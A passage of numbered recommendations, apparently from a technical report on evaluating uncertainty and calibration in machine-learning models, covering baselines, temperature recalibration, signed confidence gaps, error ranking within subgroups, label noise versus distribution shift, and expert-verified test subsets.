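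3. Include a forecaster that always states the base rate, or for regression the overall distribution of outcomes. Any useful model has to beat its proper score. For detecting errors, include plain softmax confidence as well.

4. Recalibrate every method in the same way, on the same held-out examples, before comparing proper scores. Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues recommended this for image classifiers in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), because differences that a single temperature would remove can decide a comparison. Take forecaster C from the start of the report, who said 0.99 or 0.01 when the true frequencies were 0.9 and 0.1. C's log score of 0.470 is worse than the 0.423 of a calibrated forecaster who can only distinguish groups with frequencies of 0.85 and 0.15. After temperature scaling, C scores 0.325 and is clearly better. Report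 the scores before recalibration too, since some users will have no labels with which to recalibrate.

5. Report accuracy, and the gap between average confidence and accuracy with its sign. ECE leaves out the sign, but overconfidence and underconfidence need opposite corrections. Accuracy is necessary because ECE can fall under distribution shift while the model makes more mistakes.

6. Measure the ranking of errors with AUGRC, or with the error rate at the share of answers that people will accept. Then repeat the measurement within each kind of input, such as each hospital or camera. A good overall ranking may come only from differences between these groups. If the calibration also differs between them at the same stated confidence, the model has grouping loss that one overall correction can't remove.

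7. Vary distribution shift and label noise separately before combining them. If wrong training labels make a network 12 points underconfident, it will appear calibrated on new data where its accuracy is 12 points lower and its confidence is unchanged. Testing clean and noisy training labels on both familiar and shifted data would reveal both effects. Each combination needs several training runs, because a single run can't show how much of a difference is due to chance.

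8. Set aside a subset of test examples with labels that several experts have checked, and don't use it for training or recalibration. Corrections such as the noise-corrected ECE depend on assumptions about how annotators make mistakes, and this subset is a way to check them. It should be a random sample, since a subset of only easy cases would make the model look better than it is. With 500 checked labels and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the accuracy is 1.8 percentage points. That is enough to detect the 20-point gap that can result from wrong labels, but not to rank two models whose accuracy differs by one point.
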